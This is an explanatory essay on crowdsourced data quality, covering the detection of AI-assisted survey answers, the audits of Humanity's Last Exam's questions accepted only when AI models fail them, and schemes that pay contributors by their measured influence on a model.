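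Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) ran the best recent test, in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. They took human answers from three surveys that predate modern chatbots and created AI versions of them. They then scored six detectors by how often each ranked a random AI answer as more suspicious than a random human one, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93 when a model had written the whole answer from the question alone, and between 0.64 and 0.74 when the model had only polished a person's own answer. The hardest case was an agent that imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, for which even the best detectors averaged 0.61.

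Wang and colleagues did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Agents skipped fewer optional questions than people did, wrote answers of more even length, and kept closer to the subject. In one survey, agents typically filled in ten boxes where people filled in two. A simple score based on these habits needed only five answer sets known to be human for comparison, and raised the average from 0.61 to 0.75. This supports the advice to judge the overall pattern. But at a threshold that flags 5% of honest people, the score would catch only 28% of the agents, and where most contributors are honest, many of the people flagged would be innocent. The score also needs several written answers from each person, so it can't help with a job that consists of one paragraph or a series of clicks.

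Unusually fast work is not a very good sign that a contributor used AI, though 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers named it as one. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes over the survey, compared with six for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that they were quicker. They may have used AI to save effort more than time, or done other things while the survey was open. NORC, an American research organisation, also warns that AI help makes response times less reliable for telling people from bots.

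A traditional comprehension question worked better. Chatbots answered it easily, but only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the writing but carelessly clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

Making AI harder to use can bring back older shortcuts. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants answered open-ended questions with words like "yes" or irrelevant phrases like "traffic jam". At least 27.5% still seemed to be using AI. Blocking pasting also removes the copy-and-paste record, which had been the best evidence of who was using AI.

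### Why the answers come out alike

Xu and Malkin asked everyone who they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people they suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 did. That larger group most often named someone they knew, such as a friend or a dead relative.

The same thing happened with a serious question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The suspected AI answers had an average similarity of 0.535 to each other, compared with 0.347 for the rest, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. They also covered more themes, with a median of four each instead of one. A reviewer who reads one answer at a time would probably prefer them, just as a reviewer who reads one caption at a time wouldn't object to a human-written template.

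Some of this sameness may have other causes. The published percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, where some participants may have been working together. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that summaries labelled as AI-written were more alike, but their classifier picks out text that resembles ChatGPT's, so some similarity was inevitable. In the comparison Zulkey describes, the researchers avoided both problems by generating the AI answers themselves and comparing them with human answers from before ChatGPT. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A requester who wants to know how people talk about these groups needs that language in the data.

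Rare views are affected most because a model tends to give the answer most typical of its training. Contributors who paste the same instructions into the same few models therefore get similar answers, whatever they would have said themselves. Rilla and colleagues argue that this exaggerates the central tendency and hides real variation, even in a diverse group of participants. Paying for acceptance makes this worse, since a contributor with an unusual opinion has no financial reason to add it to a draft that will already pass.

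When contributors all use the same model, they can also miss things that at least one of them would have noticed alone. If ten people independently read a message, and each has a 20% chance of noticing a veiled threat in it, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them notices. If all ten instead paste the message into a model that recognises such threats half the time, and all get the same answer, the chance that anyone reports the threat falls to 50%, even though the model is better at the task than any of the ten. This only matters to a requester who keeps the individual answers, because a majority vote would usually have discarded a lone report anyway.

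### Where AI help improves the work

AI-written answers aren't always worse. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as AI-written kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, while the human ones kept 31%. Telling people not to use AI also lowered the number of keywords in the summaries classified as human. A requester who only wants accurate summaries might reasonably allow AI, although using the model directly would probably be cheaper than paying workers to use it.

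Help with wording is also easy to defend. The most common reason people gave in the study Zulkey describes was needing help to express their thoughts. Xu distinguishes this from asking a model what people generally think about a subject, which produces an opinion the contributor may not hold. The nurse who spotted a dangerous dose might write rough notes in her second language and have a model tidy them up. The requester would still get her observation, perhaps stated more clearly. A ban that covers even grammar tools and translation, like the one for OpenAI's reviewers, rules out this help along with the cheating. But it is much easier to enforce than a rule about whose idea something was, and even light editing can change what a writer meant.

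Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that AI use is less of a concern in factual tasks, lookups, and work that people and AI openly do together. A requester can check the results of the first two against a source. Opinions, preferences and judgement calls can't be checked this way, and even permitted AI help with them can do damage.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a language model's suggestions affect annotation, using 410 annotators. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which they could reject.

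The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, although part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They did make annotators more confident, and they changed the labels a great deal. Annotators working alone confirmed 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen, while those who saw its suggestions confirmed 81% to 87%. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, the share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%. A requester relying on agreement checks would have thought the annotators had become much better at the job.

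GPT-4 would have seemed better too. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels against the human ones using F1, which penalises both wrong and missed labels and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

AI suggestions can also make a rare label more common. People working alone found only four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw suggestions found 19. GPT-4 may have detected cases that most people overlooked, or it may have applied the label too freely. We can't tell which from the experiment, because the only standard was the annotators' own judgment, which the suggestions had changed. Experts might also have rejected more of the suggestions than crowd workers did.

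For labels like these, a requester needs to know what the person contributed beyond what the model would have produced. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to score annotators on that contribution. The method detected low-effort cheating in tests on real datasets, but the paper leaves distinguishing harmful cheating from productive collaboration with AI to future work.

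## Test questions accepted only if AI models fail them

Some benchmark developers accept a question only if leading AI models get it wrong, because a question that every model can answer doesn't show which model is better. This reverses the usual incentive to give the expected answer. The nurse who noticed a dangerous dose would do well under such a rule, but so would someone who had got the dose wrong, since the models would disagree with both of them. (Payment for measured influence on a model can also reward outliers.)

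The rule helps by making simple templates unprofitable. Someone who makes captions false by adding "not" earns nothing extra once the model has learned that trick. Researchers used the rule to collect Adversarial NLI, a 2020 dataset of sentence pairs like those in SNLI. Contributors tried to fool a model, the researchers trained a stronger model on the results, and contributors then tried to fool that one. Dynabench, an online platform, extended the approach to other language tasks. Most of these examples were short passages of ordinary English, so other people could check the labels fairly quickly, but checking is much harder when the question needs a specialist.

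### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions with short, fixed answers. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. The two organisations and the contributors describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

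The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with at least one accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Since there were only 550 prizes, most accepted questions earned no money, and the main reward for many contributors was probably co-authorship.

Contributors first had to test each question on several leading models. According to Scale AI, these included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if the models did no better than chance. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed. Human reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the public exam and a private set.

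The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields and came from Scale AI's Outlier platform. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews with suggestions for improving it. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers chose which of the better questions to include. But *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers didn't have to verify a contributor's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

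This limit is understandable, because five minutes on each of 13,000 questions comes to about 1,080 hours, and an hour on each would come to 13,000. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes per question, but the rule limited only what they had to check, so some may have spent longer. Still, a contributor could expect a strict model test and a fairly light check on the answer.

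In early tests, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers acknowledge that these low scores were "partially by design", since they had tried to remove questions the models could answer. The scores weren't zero because models don't always give the same answer twice. Some questions must therefore have been accepted because a model that could often answer them happened to fail during screening.

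### Three audits and what they counted

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that published research directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse checked 321 questions using one of its own agents and some independent experts, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Published research supported about half of the answers, and the verdict on roughly a fifth depended on interpretation.

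One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. HLE's answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it would behave as a noble gas, and that published lists of the Earth's gases leave it out. Another question asked what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating. The official answer was nectar, but FutureHouse could find no good source for it. The lack of a source is a reason to distrust the answer but doesn't prove it wrong, and the contributor had said that several papers recorded snakeflies eating nectar.

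FutureHouse blamed the requirement that AI models fail the questions. It believed this incentive had led to "gotcha" questions that confused their own writers and reviewers.

The organisers then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions, and experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Phan and colleagues say the figure would be 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to count against a question, which they consider closer to FutureHouse's method. So more than half of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from how the two groups counted. The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam as a whole.

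A team at the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models also tried each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts then proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

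| Check | Questions covered | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disagree with the answer | 18% |
| Organisers, stricter count | The same subset | One expert disagrees | 25% |
| Organisers, overall estimate | Public exam | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
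| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | The question did not pass unchanged | 73% |

The last figure isn't an error rate, because some of the revised questions had a correct answer and only a faulty explanation, and others needed a formatting repair. "Uncertain" could mean that experts disagreed or that the team lacked the specialist knowledge to decide. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and was more cautious with subjects that have less clear-cut answers. About 60% of the mathematics questions that failed the first stage still had a valid answer.

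The model scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions had more serious problems. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and reported separate scores for those where the question or answer had changed, not just the explanation. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 percentage points on the full set and 29.9 on the changed questions. If its score elsewhere stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. These estimates are much closer to the other audits' figures than 73% is, although they still include questions with only formatting faults.

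GPT-5.2's score on the changed questions rose from 14% to 52%, so models had apparently been marked wrong for many correct answers. But some of that rise may come from the method, because the experts could see where models disagreed with the official answer. This made them more likely to notice a wrong official answer when models had disagreed with it than when models had made the same mistake.

### How honest mistakes pile up

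FutureHouse's explanation is plausible, but a model-failure rule would raise the share of mistakes in an exam even if every contributor were honest. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and accidentally give a wrong official answer for 5% of them. The models solve 80% of the 950 valid questions, so 190 are accepted. On the other 50, the models give the same wrong answer as the contributor only 2% of the time, so 49 are accepted. Of the 239 accepted questions, 49, or 20.5%, have wrong answers.

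The cause is that models "fail" nearly every question with a wrong official answer, however easy it is. If *s* is the share of valid questions that models can solve and *m* is the share of wrong answers they match, the test multiplies the odds that a question is wrong by

(1 − m) / (1 − s).

Here this is 0.98/0.20, or 4.9. The multiplier grows as models improve, even though the contributors are no less careful.

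| Valid questions that models can solve | Valid questions kept | Wrong questions kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9.4% |
| 80% | 190 | 49 | 20.5% |
| 90% | 95 | 49 | 34.0% |
| 98% | 19 | 49 | 72.1% |

Reviewers can undo this, but to get back to 5% in the original example, they would need to catch 39 of the 49 wrong questions without rejecting any valid ones. A reviewer who spends five minutes reading the explanation may catch careless errors but miss plausible ones.

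These figures are invented, but HLE's numbers are compatible with them. About 19% of the logged attempts passed the model test, compared with 24% in the example. Some of these attempts were revisions of the same question. For a fifth of the 13,000 that passed to be wrong, fewer than 4% of the 70,000 attempts would have had to be wrong. If we use the multiplier of 4.9 and ignore the reviewers, error rates of only 4.3% and 7.7% among the submissions would produce rates of 18% and 29% in the finished exam. Specialists writing difficult questions could easily make that many mistakes. If the reviewers removed some of the errors, the original rate must have been higher.

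In a recent study of MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, most of the disputed questions had wrong official answers. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 of the benchmark's questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The official answer was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions (91%), or about 1.2% of all the questions tested. In 61 cases the models' shared answer was correct. A requester who had kept only the disputed questions, hoping they were the hardest, would have kept mostly questions with wrong official answers.

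HLE's ban on questions that people can look up may have a similar effect. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how, in April 2025, the organisers looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine. They inspected these by hand and removed those with easily found answers. This is sensible in a test of reasoning and expert knowledge, but a search will often confirm a correct answer and rarely a false one, so the check probably removed more valid questions than wrong ones. It also makes HLE look worse in any audit that, like FutureHouse's, depends on finding the answer in published papers.

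None of this rules out gaming. If contributors knowingly submitted doubtful answers, those answers would add to the 5%, and nearly all of them would pass the test too. If another 20 of the 1,000 questions had deliberately false answers, the final share of wrong questions would rise from 20.5% to about 27%. An audit that found 27% wouldn't show whether those 20 were deliberate or contributors had got 7% of their questions wrong by mistake.

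Testing questions on the models only affects which ones are accepted, so any effect of the incentive on what people write would be visible in the submissions before they are tested. If those submissions contained more errors than similar experts make when they earn a fee for any sound question, the incentive would be the likely cause. The audits of HLE all start from the finished exam, so they don't allow this comparison.

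### Writing against the models

One HLE contributor said they submitted two multiple-choice questions about materials science and, as far as they remembered, did so only after every model had failed them, although they understood that the rules allowed one model to guess correctly. For one question, they chose a subject where later work had corrected false ideas in the published literature, because they thought models might find it harder. HLE accepted only the other question, and the contributor didn't know why.

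The contributor wrote this question to defeat a model, but that isn't gaming. They believed the answer, and a question about a corrected misconception tests something worth knowing. Such questions are risky to check in a hurry, because a reviewer may find the older papers that contain the misconception before the newer ones that correct it. An auditor could make the same mistake and record a good answer as contradicted by the literature.

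The organisers also encouraged contributors to change details of a question, such as the number of answer choices, if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The guidelines allowed trivia and local customs as well as graduate-level problems, so FutureHouse's complaint that the oganesson question is trivia, not research, applies partly to the guidelines themselves.

Repeated editing can introduce mistakes even when the contributor is acting in good faith. Suppose a contributor keeps rewording a sound question that the models can answer. Each new version has a 4% chance of being too hard for the models and a 4% chance of containing an accidental ambiguity that makes them fail. The contributor stops at the first version the models fail, which is as likely to be ambiguous as hard. The contributor may easily miss the ambiguity because they already know what the question is supposed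 to mean.

Gaming begins when a contributor doubts a question's official answer but submits the question anyway because the models give a different one. Suppose a valid problem that no model can solve takes a specialist eight hours to write and has a 40% chance of acceptance, while a trick question with a debatable answer takes half an hour and has a 10% chance. The specialist can then expect one acceptance for every 20 hours spent on hard problems, or one for every five hours spent on trick questions. Trick questions are therefore the better choice for someone who wants only the co-authorship. The cash prizes are an incentive to write good questions instead, at least if the organisers recognise the best work. Contributors also had to attach their name and institution to each question, and many academics would presumably rather not sign a bad one.

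An answer rarely shows what its writer was thinking. Zhai and colleagues give an example from speculative decoding, a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept if the same model does both jobs. In theory, it should always accept. HLE's answer was below 100%, because the two steps run slightly different calculations on the hardware and get slightly different results. Zhai and colleagues corrected it to exactly 100%.

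A contributor could have added the hardware detail to catch models that knew the theory, but an engineer who had seen such discrepancies could have given the same answer sincerely and might still defend it. Either way, the question would be more likely to pass the model test with this answer than with the textbook one, which any well-trained model is likely to give.

### Paying people to find the errors

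The organisers' first public remedy was a *bug bounty*, a reward for people who report faults. Scale AI invited anyone outside the two organisations to report major errors in HLE until 21 March 2025. It paid nothing for minor typos, and only the first person to report an error could claim a reward. The organisers then removed every question with a correctly reported error, along with the easily searched questions, and replaced some of these with questions from a reserve. This reduced the public exam from 2,700 questions to 2,500.

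A bounty gives people a reason to do the checking that reviewers didn't have to do. But the organisers alone decided whether a report was valid, and they didn't guarantee payment even for a valid one. With no certainty of a reward, a person would do better to look for obvious mistakes than to spend a day on an obscure chemistry question. Anyone who posted an error publicly also lost the right to a reward. This rule helped keep the questions out of models' training data, but it made it harder for specialists to discuss doubtful answers.

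FutureHouse published its results four months after the bounty ended, so the bounty had left many disputed answers in place. Nobody published a comparable figure from before the bounty, so the results don't show that it failed. But the remaining errors were probably the ones that take longest to confirm, which a five-minute check also tends to miss.

Phan and colleagues also introduced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that the organisers can keep revising after release. They can correct errors as they are found and update disputed answers as a field learns more. But models tested months apart may have answered different questions, so developers need to say which version they used. Correcting the official answers matters more as models improve. If a fifth of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 80%.

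Rewards for defeating models are still in use. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The contest accompanies a benchmark of 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, say they chose the original prompts for simplicity, relatability and "Shock Value", meaning that a model's failure should be surprising.

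The five best models answer 96% to 98% of these prompts correctly on a single attempt, so few of the official answers can be wrong unless the models share the same mistakes. Wrong answers are a bigger problem among new contest entries that the models fail. If models can solve 97% of valid tasks and only 1% of 1,000 entries have a wrong answer, the models will fail about 30 valid tasks and 10 with wrong answers, so a quarter of the entries that seem to stump them will be errors. However, a judge can find most of those errors by counting the mugs.

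## Payment by measured influence on a model

Reviews, agreement checks and model tests all happen before anyone trains a model on a contribution. Another proposal is to train the model first and then pay contributors according to how much their data changed it. Contributors would no longer have to guess what a reviewer likes. The nurse who noticed a dangerous dose could earn money for a rating that improved the model, even if four people had disagreed. The ten-thousandth caption made false by adding "not" would earn almost nothing, because the model would already have learned the pattern.

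Payments would depend on *data attribution* methods, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's outputs. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) ask how to divide the money fairly if 1,000 patients supply the medical histories used to train a model that predicts heart disease. More recently, copyright lawsuits have drawn attention to the idea. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers, commercial attribution firms and organisations that collect royalties have all called for paying authors this way.

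### Three measures of influence

All the measures need a *validation set*, examples that the requester keeps out of training and uses to score the model. Let V(S) be the score of a model trained on data from the people in group S.

The simplest measure is the *leave-one-out value*:

value of i = V(everyone) − V(everyone except i)

If the model scores 80% with everyone's data and 79% without yours, your data is worth one percentage point. To calculate this exactly, the requester has to train one extra model for each contributor.

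The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, is a contributor's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which contributors could join. With n contributors, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include contributor i, and |S| is the number of people in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those people arrive before i, and the second is what i adds to the group. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, favour this measure because it is the only one that meets four conditions: the payments add up to the full value, people who contribute equally earn the same, useless data earns nothing, and the payment for two tasks together is the sum of the payments for each.

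Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a score for every group of contributors. With 20 contributors there are more than a million groups, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders in which contributors could be added. Ghorbani and Zou also stop adding contributors to an order once further data hardly changes the score.

*Influence functions* avoid retraining. They estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more:

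I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, t is a validation example, and L is the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with each of the model's internal settings. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each setting. A negative I means that z helps, because giving it more weight would reduce the loss on t. Deleting z from a set of n examples would change the loss on t by about −I/n.

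To use the formula, the requester needs only the finished model, its loss function, the training data and the validation examples. But the formula assumes that training has found the settings with the lowest possible loss and that the loss has a single smooth minimum. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found that its estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Large neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions, although Koh and Liang argue that the estimates can still be useful.

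Under all of these measures, the value of a label depends on the type of model, the other contributors and the validation set. Contributors therefore can't know the price of their work until someone has trained a model.

### Two people with the same data

Suppose Ana and Ben hold identical data. A model trained on either copy or on both is worth $1.

If Ana and Ben submit the same data, leave-one-out pays them both nothing, because the requester would still have the data if either of them were removed. Agarwal and colleagues reject the measure for this reason. It is also a poor way to pay for labels, since two people who independently reported the same coded insult would both go unpaid. Anyone willing to work for nothing could also eliminate a rival's pay by submitting the same data.

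Suppose Ana and Ben submit the same data, which improves a model by an amount worth $1. The Shapley value pays each contributor the average value their data adds across all the orders in which the contributions could arrive. Whoever comes first adds the whole $1, and each comes first in half the orders, so each earns 50 cents. If Ana submits her data again from a second account, each of the three accounts comes first in a third of the orders and earns 33 cents. Ana then collects 67 cents and Ben's pay falls to 33 cents, although the model is no better than before.

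A third name would bring Ana's total to 75 cents, a fourth to 80 and a fifth to 83. Each new name adds less than the one before, with gains falling from 17 cents to 8, 5 and 3. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that this pattern holds whenever data has diminishing returns and copies add no value. The copier's total never falls as copies are added, and it approaches what the copier's data would be worth if nobody else had contributed.

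In this example, an identity check would remove the incentive if it made a second account cost more than 17 cents per dollar at stake. Without such a check, Ben can get back to 50 cents only by opening a second account himself.

Without diminishing returns, copying can hurt the person who does it. If Ana's and Ben's data are useful only in combination, they again start with 50 cents each, but when Ana submits hers under two names, her total falls to 33 cents and Ben's rises to 67. A group becomes worth $1 once it includes Ben and at least one of Ana's names, so Ben adds the full $1 unless he joins first, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Copying therefore pays best for ordinary data that many people could supply.

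### Payment rules that resist copying

Agarwal and colleagues discourage copying by reducing each Shapley payment according to how similar the data is to everyone else's. They multiply the payment by exp(−λ × total similarity), where an identical dataset has a similarity of 1. They prove that setting λ to the natural logarithm of 2 is enough to make copying unprofitable, apart from a small error from sampling the orders in which datasets are added. At that setting, the penalty halves a contributor's payment for each additional identical dataset in the market.

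Han and colleagues examine two other rules. The *Banzhaf value* is the plain average of what a contributor adds to every possible group of other contributors. The *Robust Shapley value*, which they introduce, gives less weight to small groups, where a copy is most likely to be added before the original and get credit for it.

The table applies these rules to Ana and Ben. The figures are in cents, out of the $1 that their data is worth.

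| Payment rule | Each person, if both are honest | Ana, using two names | Ben, after Ana copies | Unpaid after Ana copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley | 50 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 25 | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| Banzhaf | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Robust Shapley | 50 | 33 | 17 | 50 |

Every rule that takes away Ana's profit also leaves some of the money unpaid. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when sellers are anonymous. Three identical datasets could come from three people, or from two people, one of whom uses two names. A rule that pays out everything and treats identical data alike has to give each name a third in both cases, so the person with two names gets two thirds instead of half. If the requester keeps the unpaid money, the requester profits from judging contributions to be similar.

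Ben loses more than Ana under all three copy-resistant rules that pay anything. With the similarity penalty, Ana's copying costs her about 8 cents and Ben 17. With the Banzhaf value, she can halve Ben's pay without losing any of her own, though a third name would start to cost her money. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) points out that the similarity penalty is open to such spiteful copying. Contributors who compete for places on a project might well have a motive to do it.

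The penalty would also be severe in a large crowd of honest people. Suppose 1,001 contributors each have data with a similarity of only 0.01 to everyone else's. Each person's total similarity is 10, so the rule halves their pay ten times, leaving about a thousandth of it. Agarwal and colleagues designed the rule for a market in data streams, and a requester could adapt it by ignoring low similarities. But honest contributors who answer the same question often give the same answer, and penalising them as if they had copied discourages them from confirming what others have seen. An honest contributor with unusual knowledge would keep more of their pay than most, because the penalty is smaller for data that nobody else has.

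Ohrimenko and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, call the similarity penalty a heuristic and propose a different copy-resistant market. But according to Falconer and colleagues, that market requires every seller to have a prediction problem to solve. Someone who labels posts on Mechanical Turk usually doesn't have one. Falconer and colleagues instead change how the Shapley calculation handles missing data, so that one seller's data no longer gets credit for standing in for another's. They prove that their version resists both profitable and spiteful copying, and test it on wind power forecasts. But the proof covers fairly simple statistical models, and applying it to a chatbot would take further work.

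A contributor might also alter the copies slightly to avoid detection. Han and colleagues show that if the altered copies add almost nothing to one another, the changes bring almost no extra pay. This guarantee weakens as the changes get larger. Language models make this a bigger problem than it was in 2020, since they can reword the same example many times at almost no cost, and the versions may look different enough to earn separate payments.

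A payment rule that resists copying can still reward false data. It can pay a contributor the same amount for one false dataset as for ten copies of it. Other researchers have therefore designed payments that compare datasets to reward truthfulness.

### The validation set decides what is useful

Suppose a requester scores a model on 1,000 posts, of which 10 are in a dialect. Ana labels posts in that dialect, and her work raises the model's accuracy on them from 50% to 90%, so it gets four more posts right. Ben labels ordinary posts and raises accuracy on the other 990 from 90% to 91%, which is about ten more posts. If the requester pays in proportion to the gain in overall accuracy, Ben earns about two and a half times as much as Ana.

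If half of the validation posts were in the dialect, the same work by Ana would produce 200 more correct answers and Ben's would produce 5, so she would earn 40 times as much as Ben. If none were, she would earn nothing. The right mixture depends on who will use the model. Ana's pay is also less certain than Ben's when the validation set contains only ten dialect posts, because one more or one fewer correct answer would change it by a quarter.

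Mistakes in the validation answers can be just as damaging. Requesters often take these answers from a majority vote. If each annotator notices a coded insult half the time, a majority of three will miss half of the insults. A model that recognised every insult would be marked wrong on the half that the majority missed, so it would score no better on these posts than a model that recognised none. A contributor who labelled every insult correctly could therefore earn nothing. Their pay would still depend on the majority's opinion, which payment by influence was supposed to prevent.

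Real data can also receive a negative value. Ghorbani and Zou used records from 22 British health centres to predict colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative Shapley value. In the data as a whole, older people were more likely to develop the disease, but in Nottingham the age difference between patients and healthy people wasn't statistically significant. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that the centre's population was different. The result could also be due to chance, since the training set had only 3,180 people, or about 145 per centre. Either way, a centre that had recorded its patients accurately would have earned nothing or owed money.

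*Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that noise in the validation set, or the number of borderline cases it contains, can systematically distort data values even when the training and validation data come from the same source. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) found that data from underrepresented groups often received lower values.

Low prices can then make the gap in the data worse. Ghorbani and Zou recommend collecting more data like the examples with high values, and in their tests this improved a disease model faster than adding patients at random. But if the validation set has few dialect posts, a requester who follows this advice will buy even fewer of them. Contributors would also have an incentive to supply more of whatever earned money last time. If they knew which examples were in the validation set, they could write data to match, like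 the contractors in Texarkana who taught the answers to the final test.

### Why strange data can earn more

Contributors can also be overpaid for unusual data, depending on the influence measure and the payment rule. Koh and Liang's formula gives more influence to training examples that the model fits badly, so outliers can dominate the scores. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) likewise observe in *RelatIF* that the most influential examples are often outliers or mislabelled.

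A very simple model shows why. Suppose it predicts how many minutes a job will take by averaging contributors' reports, and the average is 10. If we reverse the sign of the influence formula so that positive numbers mean helpful data, and use half the squared error as the loss, the credit for a report is

(actual time − 10) × (reported time − 10)

For a validation job that took 12 minutes, a report of 11 minutes earns a credit of 2 and a report of 30 minutes earns 40. The extreme report gets 20 times the credit because it raises the average much more. For a job that took 8 minutes, the credits are −2 and −40. If the validation set has equal numbers of both jobs, each report's credits cancel out and neither contributor deserves any payment.

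But a payment rule may count only the successes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) consider a rule from an earlier proposal that, for each validation example, pays a fixed amount for the training examples with the highest scores and nothing for the rest, because scores for small contributions are unreliable. Under such a rule, a contributor who reports 30 can earn money on every 12-minute job and lose nothing on the 8-minute ones. A contributor who reports 11 earns nothing if enough other reports are more extreme. In most of Wang and colleagues' image tests, only 100 of 11,000 training examples qualified for payment for each validation example.

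If a job really took 30 minutes, a report of 30 is honest and possibly valuable. But someone whose job took 11 minutes can claim the same payment by reporting 30. A requester who discards all extreme reports prevents this but also loses the honest ones.

In Ghorbani and Zou's tests, mislabelled examples and images with added noise had low Shapley values. This doesn't contradict the previous finding, because a mislabelled example can strongly affect a model while making it worse on average. Such an example scores high on a measure of the strength of its effect but low on a measure of overall benefit. Paying for average benefit is therefore safer against junk than paying for the largest individual effects. But this approach also paid the dialect speaker very little, and a requester who wants to avoid both problems needs a validation set with enough unusual cases.

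### Contributors and companies that shift the scores

Wang and colleagues showed that a dishonest contributor can exploit these measures, raising their payments in tests to between 185% and 643% of the original level. One test used Shapley values, so averaging over many groups isn't a complete defence. The largest increase, from about 1% of all payments to 6%, came in a test with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The other tests used small image classifiers and a small text model trained on Shakespeare. All the tests assumed a contributor with considerable technical skill.

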